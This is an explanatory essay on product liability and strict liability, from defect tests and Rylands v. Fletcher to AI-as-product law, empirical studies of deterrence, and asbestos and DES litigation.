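A manufacturing defect is a departure from the product's intended design, such as a flaw in one bottle. A court can compare the bottle with the maker's specifications, so it doesn't have to decide how much care was reasonable. The comparison can still be difficult. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints, a nearly new pickup hit two parked cars and its rear axle came apart. The driver said the axle failed before the collision, while Ford said the collision broke it. A jury awarded the driver $215,380, but the Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jury whether the truck departed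 from Ford's specifications.

A design defect affects every unit, so comparing a table saw with its drawings cannot show whether it should have had a blade guard. The Third Restatement usually requires the victim to show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and that the product was not reasonably safe without it. If a guard would add $20 to the cost of a saw and prevent $50 of expected injuries, a saw without one is defective. If the guard would add $80 instead, the saw is probably not defective. This comparison of cost and expected harm is close to the Hand formula for negligence.

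The third kind of defect is a missing or inadequate warning or instruction. Here too, the test is whether a reasonable warning or instruction would have reduced foreseeable risks. A manufacturer could always add another warning, so making it liable for every omission would turn it into a general insurer for its customers.

According to Pushaw, George Priest argued that section 402A's drafters wanted only to make it easier to recover for manufacturing defects. Greenman's case complicates that account because his experts blamed the Shopsmith's design. They said its screws were inadequate and described better ways of fastening the machine, and the jury could have found the manufacturer negligent on that evidence.

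Courts could instead ask what safety consumers expect, as section 402A's comments suggest. That works for an exploding bottle, but few drivers have definite expectations about how a fuel tank should behave in a high-speed crash. Under this test, an obvious danger might also never count as a defect, even if removing it would cost almost nothing. In *Arriving at Reasonable Alternative Design*, the Third Restatement's reporters, Henderson and Twerski, defend its reasonable alternative design test as the majority rule in American courts. Critics object that this test makes victims pay for expensive engineering evidence. In *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), California's Supreme Court dealt with this problem partly by shifting the burden of proof. Once the victim shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

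Henderson and Twerski have since proposed the same approach for warnings. According to Jotwell, they would require the victim to suggest a "reasonable alternative warning". That would make it harder to win with a vague complaint that the manufacturer should have said more.

Strict liability survives most clearly for manufacturing defects. In design cases, the court examines the product instead of the engineers' conduct, and a shop that only sold the product may also be liable. But the manufacturer can still win by showing that its design was reasonable, even though Traynor's rule was supposed to make reasonableness irrelevant.

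### Dangerous activities

The other line of strict liability protects neighbours, whether or not they bought anything. In 1860 the mill owner John Rylands had contractors build a reservoir in Lancashire. They found disused mine shafts under the site but did not seal them properly, and the water burst through into Thomas Fletcher's coal mine. Rylands had not been careless himself, but in *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868) the House of Lords held him liable, because someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do harm if it escapes must keep it in "at his peril". Lord Cairns limited this rule to "non-natural" uses of land, a term later courts had to define.

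Some American courts rejected the rule at first. The neighbour who could not recover from the boiler's makers in *Losee v. Clute* also sued the boiler's owner over the explosion. In *Losee v. Buchanan* (1873), the New York court refused to hold the owner liable without negligence, which left the neighbour to bear the loss. The court reasoned that society needed factories and machinery and that everyone shared the benefits.

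Strict liability later became the general American rule for "abnormally dangerous" activities. Section 520 of the Second Restatement lists six factors for courts to weigh, not all of which need to be present. The table applies them to blasting near buildings and to the shipment of a toxic chemical in the case described below.

| Factor | Blasting near buildings | Shipping acrylonitrile by rail |
|---|---|---|
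| High risk of some harm | Yes | Low on any one journey |
| Harm likely to be great | Yes | Yes, if a large amount leaks or burns |
| Reasonable care cannot remove the risk | Yes, vibration and debris remain | No, care could prevent this kind of leak |
| Not in common usage | Yes, few people do it | Arguable, since railways carry many dangerous chemicals |
| Unsuited to the place | Often | Arguable, since the railway's hubs are in cities |
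| Danger outweighs value to the community | Usually not | Probably not |

Blasting is the standard example of an abnormally dangerous activity, even though it is often valuable. Strict liability allows blasting but makes the contractor pay for the damage it causes, which may lead the contractor to choose another method.

In January 1979 American Cyanamid, a chemical manufacturer, loaded a tank car with 20,000 gallons of acrylonitrile, a flammable and toxic liquid used to make plastics and fibres. The car leaked at a railway yard near Chicago. Officials evacuated nearby homes and ordered decontamination that cost the yard's operator almost $1 million. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), the operator argued that Cyanamid should pay whether or not it had been careless.

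Judge Richard Posner, writing for the federal appeals court, refused to impose strict liability. The leak happened because somebody had failed to maintain or inspect the car properly, not because acrylonitrile corroded the tank or was impossible to contain, so the threat of negligence liability should have been enough to prevent it. Posner saw strict liability as useful where care is insufficient and the law should encourage people to move, change or reduce an activity. Rerouting chemicals around cities might not help, since longer journeys on poorer track could cause more accidents. Cyanamid was also only the shipper and did not run the trains.

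Posner's argument is persuasive if courts can find out who was careless. Several companies had handled or maintained the tank car, and the yard's operator might struggle to identify the one at fault. In *Siegler v. Kuhlman* (1972), Washington's Supreme Court had imposed strict liability after a petrol tanker's trailer came loose and the spilled fuel exploded. It did so partly because such an explosion can destroy the evidence of negligence. Posner distinguished that case because the evidence in Chicago had survived. But a company deciding whether to ship a chemical does not know whether the evidence would survive an accident.

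The Institute later reduced the six factors to two. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a highly significant risk even when everyone takes reasonable care, and if it is uncommon. Shavell objects to the second requirement. Some scholars now argue that developing the most powerful AI systems would meet both.

### Narrowed in England, abandoned in Australia, widened in India

English courts have made *Rylands* harder to use. In *Cambridge Water v. Eastern Counties Leather* (1994), solvent that a tannery had spilled over many years seeped into the ground and contaminated a water company's borehole more than a mile away. The House of Lords considered storing industrial chemicals a non-natural use of land, but held that the tannery was liable only for the kind of damage it could have foreseen. The tannery was therefore not liable, because nobody would have expected the spills, when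 they happened, to spoil a distant water supply.

In *Transco v. Stockport* (2003), water from a leaking pipe that supplied a council's block of flats washed away an embankment under a gas main, and the gas company had to pay for urgent repairs. The Lords rejected the company's claim because piping water to homes is an ordinary activity, and reserved the *Rylands* rule for exceptionally dangerous ones. Lord Hoffmann doubted that the rule had much practical value, and noted that property owners commonly insure against such damage.

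Australia's High Court went further in *Burnie Port Authority v. General Jones* (1994). A contractor's careless welding set fire to insulation at a cold store and ruined a customer's frozen vegetables. The court absorbed *Rylands* into ordinary negligence, but the customer still won. The court held that someone who allows a dangerous activity on their premises has a duty to ensure that others take care, and cannot escape that duty by hiring a contractor. Rylands himself would probably have lost under this rule too, since his contractors had been careless.

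India moved in the opposite direction. In December 1985, a year after the Bhopal gas disaster, oleum gas leaked from a factory in Delhi. In *M.C. Mehta v. Union of India*, the Supreme Court held that a business carrying on a hazardous activity is absolutely liable for the harm it causes, with none of the exceptions in *Rylands*, such as sabotage by a stranger. The Court added that larger and more prosperous companies should pay more. That could make the threat of damages matter to a rich company, but it also means the damages no longer match the harm. If two identical plants each cause $1 million of damage and the richer owner has to pay $5 million, that owner may close a plant worth running or spend too much on safety.

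The court left the victims to seek compensation elsewhere, so some later judges questioned whether its statement was binding. The Supreme Court treated it as binding in 1996, in a case about chemical factories that had polluted a village in Rajasthan.

### The economic case and its limits

The activity-level argument for strict liability, illustrated earlier with the plant, also works through prices. If a tool causes $50 of expected injuries per unit even when well made, strict liability adds $50 to its price, and people who barely need the tool will rent one or do without. Buyers who already know about the risk would do so without the higher price, so the argument is strongest when buyers underestimate the risk or when the tool injures bystanders.

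A second reason for strict liability is that courts have limited information about possible precautions. Strict liability encourages manufacturers to take precautions that courts cannot observe or would not think to demand, and to pay for research into better ones. The design-defect test loses much of this advantage because it again requires a court to decide what the manufacturer should have done.

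Traynor's argument about spreading costs has weakened since 1944, at least where most people have health insurance. In an abstract quoted by Robinette, Mark Geistfeld argues that strict liability for AI companies would make people pay twice for much of the same cover. Suppose a product injures one buyer in 1,000 and treatment costs $50,000. Buyers already pay an average of $50 each for this risk through their health insurance. If strict liability prevents a fifth of the injuries, that cost falls to $40. But the manufacturer adds $40 to the price to cover damages for the same medical bills, and perhaps $40 more for lawyers and administration, in line with the estimates Shavell cites. The average buyer's total cost therefore rises from $50 to $120.

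Injured buyers might then collect twice, but few people would choose to pay for that. If health insurers could reclaim the bills from the manufacturer, the buyer's total would fall to about $80, still $30 more than before. The rule would have to prevent enough pain, death and uninsured loss to justify the extra $30.

Geistfeld accepts that strict liability might reduce risk, because opaque AI decisions can make negligence hard to prove, but he objects that the safety gain may be smaller than the extra insurance cost. This objection is strongest for insured customers who pay that cost through higher prices, and weaker for uninsured victims and for neighbours or pedestrians who never benefit from the product. Whether strict liability prevents more accidents is a separate, empirical question.

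### Is software a product?

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which replaces one from 1985, explicitly applies strict liability to software. Member states must put it into national law, and it covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. The directive expressly includes AI systems, although Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* claims that the EU's software liability rules exclude AI. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025, which may explain the confusion. The directive does exclude free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity.

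Under the directive, a company can be liable if its update causes a smart heating system to overheat and burn down a house, even if the system was safe when it was sold. The company can also be liable for failing to supply a necessary security update while it controls the software. Victims can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. They cannot use the directive to claim for purely financial losses or for damage to property used only for business.

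The victim must still prove a defect, meaning the product lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. But the directive addresses the problem that Escola faced. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and will presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely. Companies can generally defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence.

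The United States has no equivalent federal law. Software companies usually disclaim liability in terms of service that few users read, much as Chrysler did on its order form. Hyperdimensional describes these contracts as part of a "liability wall". The contracts protect companies less against claims from people who never agreed to them.

Courts have also distinguished products from ideas. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people became seriously ill after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the book's contents were not a product, but suggested that software that fails to do its job might be one. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents sued over a Snapchat feature that displayed a user's speed and had allegedly encouraged a fatal high-speed drive. The same court held only that Section 230, which protects websites from many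 claims over what their users post, did not block the parents' claim about the app's design. It did not decide whether Snap was liable, although Hyperdimensional treats the ruling as a finding that it was.

A federal judge in Florida applied a similar distinction to chatbots in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, who used its chatbots heavily, killed himself. The judge let product liability claims proceed if they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeal court had ruled on the question.

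Classifying a chatbot as a product would not make its developer liable for every harmful answer. Each copy of a model normally works as its developer designed it, so most claims would concern its design or warnings. In many states, Garcia would have had to show that a reasonable alternative design, such as one with stronger age checks or a system that interrupted conversations about suicide, would have reduced the risk.

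Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. The bill would classify AI systems as products and allow federal claims over defective design and inadequate warnings. A narrower California law, in force since January 2026, stops companies that develop, modify or use AI from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute whether the system caused the harm at all.

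## Evidence on whether liability prevents accidents

Justice Traynor wanted manufacturers to pay for injuries partly because he thought this would lead them to prevent more injuries. Researchers have tested this idea mainly by studying what happened after states made suing harder or less rewarding. If the threat of liability makes people careful, accidents should become more common after such a change.

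Cars and hospitals also become safer for reasons unrelated to liability, so a fall in accidents after a change in liability law may have another cause. Most studies therefore compare trends in states that changed the law with trends in states that didn't. If deaths fall from 100 to 90 in states that restrict lawsuits, and from 100 to 85 in states that don't, the restrictions may have caused five deaths. This comparison works only if deaths would otherwise have followed the same trend in both groups. It fails if, for example, legislatures restrict lawsuits because accidents and claims are already rising.

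States tend to pass several liability reforms at once, which makes it hard to separate their effects. Most defendants have insurance, so lower damages may benefit the insurer without changing what the driver or doctor pays. Regulators and customers also push for safety, so liability may add little even where people respond to incentives.

Serious accidents are also rare. If one patient in 1,000 suffers a particular injury, a hospital treating 20,000 patients a year will see about 20 cases. A 10% increase would add only two cases, which could easily happen by chance. Researchers may therefore have to pool many patients and kinds of injury to detect an effect, as UCLA Center for Health Policy Research's *CA Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (2022) points out.

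### No-fault insurance and road deaths

In the 1970s, 16 American states adopted no-fault car insurance. Under it, a driver's own insurer pays for injuries regardless of who caused the crash, and victims can sue only if their injuries pass a threshold, such as a set amount in medical bills. Hammitt and Rolph (1985), in *Limiting Liability for Automobile Accidents*, estimate that modest thresholds halved the number of successful claimants and that the strictest may have excluded nine tenths of potential claimants. Careless drivers therefore faced much less liability.

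Early studies disagreed about whether no-fault insurance led to more crashes. *Assessment of the Effect of No-Fault Insurance on Fatal and Injury Accident* (Gallo, 1984), written for the US Department of Transportation, compared the 16 no-fault states with the other 34. Changes in accident rates per mile driven differed between the two groups by only about 0.7% for fatal accidents and 1.5% for injury accidents. But the test could reliably detect only differences above 7% or 8%.

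These studies also could not easily separate the effect of no-fault from that of compulsory insurance, which most no-fault states introduced at the same time. Cohen and Dehejia (2003), in *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities*, separated the two by comparing no-fault states with states that had compulsory insurance but still allowed ordinary lawsuits. Using data from 1970 to 1998, they estimate that limiting lawsuits increased road deaths by about 6%, an effect too small for Gallo's test to detect reliably. Nationwide, a 6% increase would mean 2,400 to 3,200 more deaths a year.

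Cohen and Dehejia also found no sign that states had adopted no-fault in response to a recent change in road deaths. Stricter limits on lawsuits were associated with more deaths, as the deterrence argument predicts. However, when they used only the years close to each change in the law, the estimated effect was smaller and no longer statistically significant.

Cohen and Dehejia's evidence on insurance itself is less convincing. Compulsory insurance laws reduced the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from about 13%. They estimate that each one-point reduction increased deaths by 2%, because newly insured drivers took less care. By that estimate, the laws should have increased deaths by about 5%, but their direct effect on deaths was unclear. Cohen and Dehejia suggest that drivers who stayed uninsured became more careful, since they were now breaking the law. *On the Road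 Again*, a later study covering 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates where states raised the minimum cover.

Other research on no-fault is mixed. *The Incentive Effects of No Fault Automobile Insurance* (Cummins, Phillips and Weiss, 2001) also linked it to more deaths, after allowing for states' reasons for adopting it. The legal scholar Nora Freeman Engstrom notes in a review for Jotwell that some researchers found marked increases in Quebec and New Zealand, which went further in abolishing lawsuits, while others found no effect in American states. Overall, the evidence favours a modest increase in deaths, but the size depends heavily on which states and years researchers compare.

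No-fault also did not produce the savings its supporters expected from fewer lawsuits. Insurance Journal (2010) reports that injury costs were 12% higher under no-fault than under ordinary liability in 1987, and 73% higher by 2004. RAND's *The U.S. Experience with No-Fault Automobile Insurance* attributes the growth mainly to medical costs.

### Medical malpractice

Doctors bear little of the financial cost of their own negligence. According to Engstrom, only about 2% of negligently injured patients sue, and one in six valid claims goes unpaid. If every negligent injury cost $100,000 and successful claimants recovered the full amount, the average payment per injury would be less than $1,700. The doctor's insurer would normally pay this and would rarely raise the premium afterwards.

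Insured doctors still have reasons to fear lawsuits. Currie and MacLeod (2006), in *First Do No Harm?*, point to stress, lost time and damage to reputation, which insurance doesn't cover. Any settlement also goes into a federal database that hospitals can search. A limit on damages can therefore affect even fully insured doctors, because patients have less reason to sue when they can win less.

Currie and MacLeod studied American births from 1989 to 2001 in states that changed their liability laws. One common reform capped damages for pain and suffering. Another limited joint and several liability, the rule that lets a victim collect the whole award from any one of the defendants responsible. If a court finds a doctor 70% responsible for a $1 million injury and the hospital 30% responsible, the old rule lets the patient collect the full $1 million from the hospital. Under the reform, the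 hospital owes only $300,000, and the doctor can no longer rely on it to pay the other $700,000.

| Reform | Caesarean sections | Preventable complications |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on damages for pain and suffering | About 5% more | About 6% more |
| Limit on joint and several liability | About 7% fewer | About 13% fewer |

These results contradict the common belief that doctors perform unnecessary caesareans mainly because they fear lawsuits. Caesareans pay roughly twice as much as normal deliveries, and Currie and MacLeod argue that doctors therefore perform more of them when they feel safer from lawsuits. By contrast, limits on joint liability make a doctor's liability depend more on the doctor's own conduct.

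Neither reform affected complications that doctors cannot prevent, such as breech births, which suggests that the other results reflect changes in care. Doctors also performed fewer caesareans in the year before a court struck down a cap, which fits this explanation because the higher damages also apply to births before the ruling. But the evidence that caps increased complications weakened when Currie and MacLeod left out Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas. Neither reform measurably changed newborns' health scores.

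Yang, Studdert and Subramanian (2012), in *Does Tort Law Improve the Health of Newborns, or Miscarry?*, found no link between bad birth outcomes and either malpractice premiums or tort reforms. In their review *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026) count ten findings that reforms reduced caesareans and similar procedures, ten that reforms increased them, and 30 that show no clear effect. The results are more consistent for limits on joint liability, with six findings of better obstetric outcomes and three of no clear change, although some of the six come from the same study.

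*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) provides some of the best evidence that caps on malpractice damages harm patients. It compares five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with states that did not. In an earlier version of the study, which compared Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas with 26 other states, preventable hospital injuries rose by 10% to 15% after the caps. Deaths did not noticeably increase, and the injuries rose gradually, so studies that looked only at deaths or at the first years after a reform could have missed the harm. However, the injury counts came from hospital billing records, which omit many injuries, and Zabinski and Black accept that some other change in health care could explain the rise.

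Courtemanche and Garuccio conclude that caps on malpractice damages do not generally worsen patients' outcomes. Their evidence includes many studies that found no clear effect, which they acknowledge may only reflect imprecise estimates. They received funding from the Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members could benefit from caps. But Frakes and Gruber's study of active-duty soldiers treated on military bases, who cannot sue for malpractice, also supports their conclusion. It found that doctors ordered fewer tests for these patients and spent less on their hospital care, with no sign of worse birth outcomes.

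The legal standard of care may matter more than the size of the award. Frakes and Jena (2016), in *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality*, studied states that changed the standard for doctors. Treatment appeared to improve when states raised the standard, but it did not measurably worsen when they lowered it or capped damages. The improvement came in areas where care had been relatively poor. Doctors can learn what to change from a clear rule, but perhaps not from a large award.

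*Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 37 studies and found that most showed no association between liability risk and the quality of care. An accompanying editorial, *Malpractice Liability and Quality of Care* (2020), argues that the review could have hidden a real effect by pooling studies of legal changes, some of them subtle, with studies of other measures such as claims and premiums. Even so, if malpractice liability greatly improved patient safety, more of these studies would probably have detected it.

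### Products and accidental deaths

In *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010), Polinsky and Shavell argue that liability adds little to the safety of many widely sold products, because customers avoid products with a bad reputation and regulators set minimum standards. They cite studies of small aircraft, cars and the whooping cough vaccine that found no clear improvement in safety from liability. They also stress that legal costs exceed a dollar for every dollar that reaches a victim.

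Because of those costs, liability has to prevent many accidents to be worthwhile on safety grounds alone. If a product injures 100 people a year, at a cost of $50,000 each, and half of them recover their losses in full, they receive $2.5 million, and legal expenses come to at least another $2.5 million. To justify those expenses, liability would have to prevent at least 50 further injuries a year. That would mean it had reduced injuries by a third, from 150 to 100, even before counting the cost of making the product safer.

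Goldberg and Zipursky replied that Polinsky and Shavell had drawn a sweeping conclusion from thin evidence on a few products. This objection is persuasive for products that regulators rarely examine, or whose dangers customers cannot see. Goldberg and Zipursky also argued that product liability gives injured people a way to hold a manufacturer responsible, which has value even if it prevents no accidents. That is a reason to have liability, but not evidence that it makes products safer.

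State reforms are also a poor test of product liability. A manufacturer that sells the same saw in every state is unlikely to remove its blade guard because one state has capped damages. Accidents in that state might therefore stay the same even if the manufacturer added the guard because of the threat of lawsuits nationwide.

Rubin and Shepherd's *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007) looks instead at all accidental deaths except road deaths. It associates state reforms between 1981 and 2000 with about 24,000 fewer deaths. Rubin and Shepherd suggest that lower liability costs made medicines, safety equipment and medical care cheaper, so people used more of them. That is possible, and Courtemanche and Garuccio find that caps on pain-and-suffering damages often increase the number of doctors in a state. But many accidental deaths, such as falls at home, leave the family with nobody they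 could realistically sue. The study also found that some reforms lowered deaths and others raised them, so the total depends on separating the effects of laws that states often passed together.

### Effects on innovation

Liability can lead a company to develop a safer product or to abandon the product altogether. Viscusi and Moore found signs of both in a 1993 study of American manufacturers. Research spending rose with expected liability costs when those costs were low or moderate, and fell when they were very high. At the average level, liability increased research spending relative to sales by about 15%. The study compared industries, so differences in their technology could explain part of the pattern.

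Galasso and Luo studied a sudden increase in liability risk for companies that supplied materials for medical implants. Around 1990, jaw implants made by a small company called Vitek began to fail, and Vitek went bankrupt. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied the Teflon in the implants. DuPont successfully defended itself, but spent far more doing so than it had earned from those sales. DuPont and other large suppliers stopped selling materials for permanent implants.

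Patents for implants then fell sharply compared with patents for other medical devices, while the suppliers' own patenting did not noticeably change. Implants were a tiny market that the suppliers could give up without much loss, but the implant makers could not easily replace the suppliers' materials. Congress protected most such suppliers from these lawsuits in 1998. Patents are an imperfect measure of useful innovation, and some of the abandoned implants might have been dangerous. Still, this kind of liability did little to reward safety, because the suppliers had not designed the implants and could not control how surgeons used them.

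### Why deterrence works better in some settings

Liability is most likely to prevent accidents when the person who can prevent them expects to pay for them. A driver who injures someone in a crash usually cannot hide the injury or its cause, and may pay higher insurance premiums for years. A patient may never learn that a doctor's mistake caused an injury, and even a successful claim rarely changes the doctor's premium. These differences help explain why the evidence that liability deters accidents is stronger for driving than for medicine, although it is not conclusive for either.

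The effect of liability on care depends on who pays as well as on the total amount. Limits on joint liability can reduce what a victim recovers and still encourage care, if they make the careless party pay instead of a richer one. But they won't encourage care if the careless party is judgment-proof, and the victim may then go without compensation.

Even a clear financial incentive does little when the person who pays cannot control the risk. This may be why, under workers' compensation, machinery deaths fell but coal-mining deaths rose. No study has separately varied how visible injuries are, how wealthy the defendant is and how premiums respond, so nobody knows which matters most.

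## Diffuse and delayed harms: asbestos, tobacco, opioids and toxic waste

A worker who breathes asbestos dust from a dozen companies' products may fall ill forty years later. Families near a leaking waste dump may get a cancer that also occurs in people who live far from any dump. Courts therefore often can't determine which company caused an illness, or whether the exposure caused it at all, and the company may no longer exist by the time anyone brings a claim.

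### Why ordinary proof fails

Suppose 10,000 people live near a plant, and 10 of them would normally get a certain cancer. A leak raises the number to 14, so it caused four of the cases, or 29%, but nobody can tell which four. A patient who sues in a civil case has to prove that the plant "more likely than not" caused the illness. Each of the 14 patients can show only a 29% chance that the leak was the cause, so all of them lose. If the leak raises the number to 21, it caused 11 of the cases, or 52%, and all 21 patients can win, including the 10 who would have been ill anyway.

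Among exposed people, the share of cases due to the exposure is (R − 1) / R, where R is the risk with the exposure divided by the risk without it. That share exceeds 50% when R exceeds 2. *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011) explains that some American courts therefore require a study showing that exposure more than doubles the risk, while others accept a smaller increase. Epidemiologists study groups and do not claim to know what made one person ill.

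An exposure can also be associated with a doubled risk without causing it. In an invented example from Green and colleagues, drinkers get emphysema twice as often as non-drinkers, but only because more of them smoke. About 8% of smokers and 2% of non-smokers get it, whether or not they drink.

The all-or-nothing rule gives the plant poor incentives even when the science is right. If each cancer does $1 million of harm, the plant pays as follows:

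| Cases | Harm the leak caused | Paid under "more likely than not" | Paid under proportional liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | $4 million | $0 | $4 million |
| 21 | $11 million | $21 million | $11 million |

Under proportional liability, each victim recovers a share of the loss equal to the probability that the defendant caused it. Stremitzer and Tabbach credit Shavell, among others, with proposing this rule. The plant pays for the total harm it caused, but the four people it actually harmed recover only 29% of their losses. Some courts use the rule when a doctor negligently misses a disease that would probably have killed the patient anyway. The rule is less practical for small risks. If a leak raises the number of cases in a million people from 1,000 to 1,010, each victim could claim about 1% of the loss, or $10,000, which might not cover the fee for one expert witness.

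Delay weakens the incentive further. A company that earns 7% a year on its money can meet a $1 million bill due in 30 years by setting aside about $131,000 today. It would therefore lose money on a $200,000 precaution that prevented the bill. If its managers also think there is an even chance that the company will have closed by then, they would value avoiding the bill at only about $66,000. Discounting future harm can be reasonable, but people may value their future health more highly than a company's rate of return implies. At 3%, the same bill is equivalent to about $412,000 today, and the precaution is worth taking.

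### Asbestos

Asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, comes only from asbestos, and asbestos is the only known cause of mesothelioma, a deadly cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. For these diseases, the difficulty was establishing whose asbestos was responsible.

Clarence Borel installed insulation, mostly in Texas, from 1936 until asbestosis disabled him in 1969. He testified that he blew dust out of his nostrils by the handful at the end of the day. He knew the dust was bad for him, but he and his workmates believed it dissolved in the lungs. Workers' compensation generally stopped workers from suing their employers, so he sued eleven manufacturers of the insulation. He developed mesothelioma and died before the case came to trial.

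The Fifth Circuit's *Borel v. Fibreboard Paper Products Corporation* (1973) sets out what the manufacturers could have known. A British doctor described a case of asbestosis in 1924, and by the mid-1930s medical opinion accepted the hazard. A 1945 survey of American shipyard insulators found only three cases, but 95% of the men had done the work for less than ten years, too short a time for most cases to appear. In 1965 Irving Selikoff and his colleagues reported signs of asbestosis in almost half of the 1,522 insulation workers they had examined, and in more than 90% of those with over forty years in the trade. During Borel's career, no manufacturer warned insulation workers or tested its products' effects on them.

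The jury found most of the manufacturers negligent, but it found Borel careless too, which defeated his negligence claim under Texas law at the time. His claim of strict liability for a defective product succeeded. The Fifth Circuit upheld the verdict, holding that a manufacturer must have an expert's knowledge of its product, test it, and warn of the dangers it could foresee. This was close to a negligence standard, since a manufacturer did not have to warn of dangers that nobody could have discovered. Borel's widow did not have to show which company's dust had killed him. Each exposure could add to the damage, so the court made the remaining six defendants jointly and severally liable for $58,534, the part of the $79,436 award that earlier settlements had not covered.

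More than 20,000 people had sued over asbestos by the early 1980s. Johns-Manville, the leading defendant, was still a large working business when it filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of the claims it expected. Its reorganisation plan created a trust in 1988 to pay present and future victims. According to Senate testimony by Lederer (2005), Manville had held roughly 30% of the American asbestos market, and the trust had received 558,104 claims by the end of 2002. The trust did not have enough money to pay these claims in full, and for decades it has paid less than a tenth of the value it calculates for each claim.

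Congress later amended the bankruptcy law so that other companies could set up similar trusts if 75% of current asbestos claimants voted for the plan. People who will fall ill later cannot vote, so a law firm with thousands of mildly affected clients can have more influence over a plan than the people who will need the money most.

RAND's 2005 monograph on asbestos litigation reports about 730,000 claimants and at least 8,400 defendants through 2002, and 73 bankruptcies by mid-2004. More than 90% of new claims in the late 1990s came from people without cancer, many of whom could still live and work normally. They had reason to sue early, because waiting could put them past the legal deadline. Some courts created "inactive dockets", which let people register a claim and pursue it only if they became ill. Other courts tried claims together, sometimes hundreds or thousands at once. This saved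 court time but made it harder to weigh what each company had done to each worker.

Companies and insurers spent about $70 billion on asbestos litigation through 2002. Carroll, Hensler and colleagues found in *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives* (2005) that 42 cents of each dollar went to claimants, 31 cents to defence costs, and 27 cents to the claimants' own lawyers and expenses. The American Academy of Actuaries (2007) cites estimates of $200 billion to $265 billion for the eventual total.

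The lawsuits probably helped to end the use of asbestos. American consumption peaked in 1973, the year of the *Borel* decision, and had fallen by more than 90 percent by 1990. A court struck down most of a federal ban in 1991, but federal limits on workplace dust had become stricter while consumption fell, so liability does not explain the whole decline. The decline also came too late for people who had already breathed the dust. As the original manufacturers went bankrupt, lawyers pursued companies with a smaller part in the exposure, and RAND warns that this undermines deterrence. If managers believe their companies will have to pay whatever they do, the threat of a lawsuit gives them no reason to be careful.

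### Old policies and new claims

The manufacturers' insurers had even less opportunity to reduce the harm. Standard liability policies covered injuries that happened during the policy year, whenever the victim sued. An insurer that sold a policy in 1955 might have to pay a claim on it in 1985, when it was too late to raise the premium or inspect the factory.

Courts had to decide when an asbestos injury "happens". A worker might have breathed dust from 1950 to 1960 and learned of his illness in 1980. Some courts held the insurers from the years of exposure responsible, and others the insurer in the year the disease appeared. In *Keene Corp. v. Insurance Company of North America* (1981), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that every policy in force from first exposure to diagnosis applied. Keene could choose which insurer would pay first, up to the policy's limit. This got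 more money to victims, but it made insurers pay for a risk that few had priced.

These long-tail claims also reached reinsurers. Underwriters at Lloyd's of London had reinsured many American policies, and old asbestos and pollution claims contributed heavily to Lloyd's losses of about £8 billion between 1988 and 1992. In 1996 Lloyd's moved its pre-1993 liabilities into a separate company, Equitas.

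Many insurers turned to "claims-made" policies, which cover only claims that arrive while the policy is in force. The insurer can then change its price every year as it learns more. But a manufacturer whose product proves dangerous may lose its cover just as the victims begin to sue.

### When nobody knows which company did it

Doctors gave the hormone DES to pregnant women from the 1940s until 1971 to prevent miscarriages. The drug could cause a rare cancer in their daughters, usually more than ten years after birth. About 200 companies had made DES to the same formula, and pharmacists filled prescriptions with whichever brand they had. Judith Sindell could not find out which company had made the pills her mother took.

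California already had a rule for a simpler version of this problem. In a 1948 case, two hunters fired carelessly in the same direction and one of them hit a man in the eye. The court required each hunter to prove that the shot was not his, and held both liable because neither could. Applying this rule to DES would have been unfair, because Sindell was suing only a few of the 200 companies, and perhaps none of those few had made the pills her mother took.

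The California Supreme Court's *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) adopted market-share liability instead. A victim who sues companies with a substantial share of the market can recover from each in proportion to its sales, unless the company proves it could not have made the drug that injured the victim. Suppose three companies sold 40%, 30% and 20% of the DES, and a victim's losses are $1 million. They pay $400,000, $300,000 and $200,000. The victim does not recover the remaining $100,000, and the court confirmed in 1988 that defendants do not have to make it up. In any one case, at least two of the three companies pay for an injury they did not cause, but over a thousand similar cases each pays for about as much harm as it caused.

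Justice Richardson, dissenting, objected that a company might have to pay even when it probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury. He pointed out that Sindell would do better than an ordinary victim, who can sue only the person responsible and gets nothing if that person is bankrupt. He also feared that the rule would discourage new drugs. His point about unequal treatment is hard to answer on grounds of fairness, but the majority has the better argument on deterrence, because otherwise every company could have escaped payment by selling the same drug as its competitors.

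In 1985 the California Supreme Court held that a company with 10% of national sales did not have the "substantial" share the rule required. In 1989 New York's highest court went further than California's, refusing to release even a company that could prove it had not made the pills in question. McGuire's *Market-Share Liability After Hymowitz and Conley* reports that states with about 70 million people had accepted some version of the rule by then.

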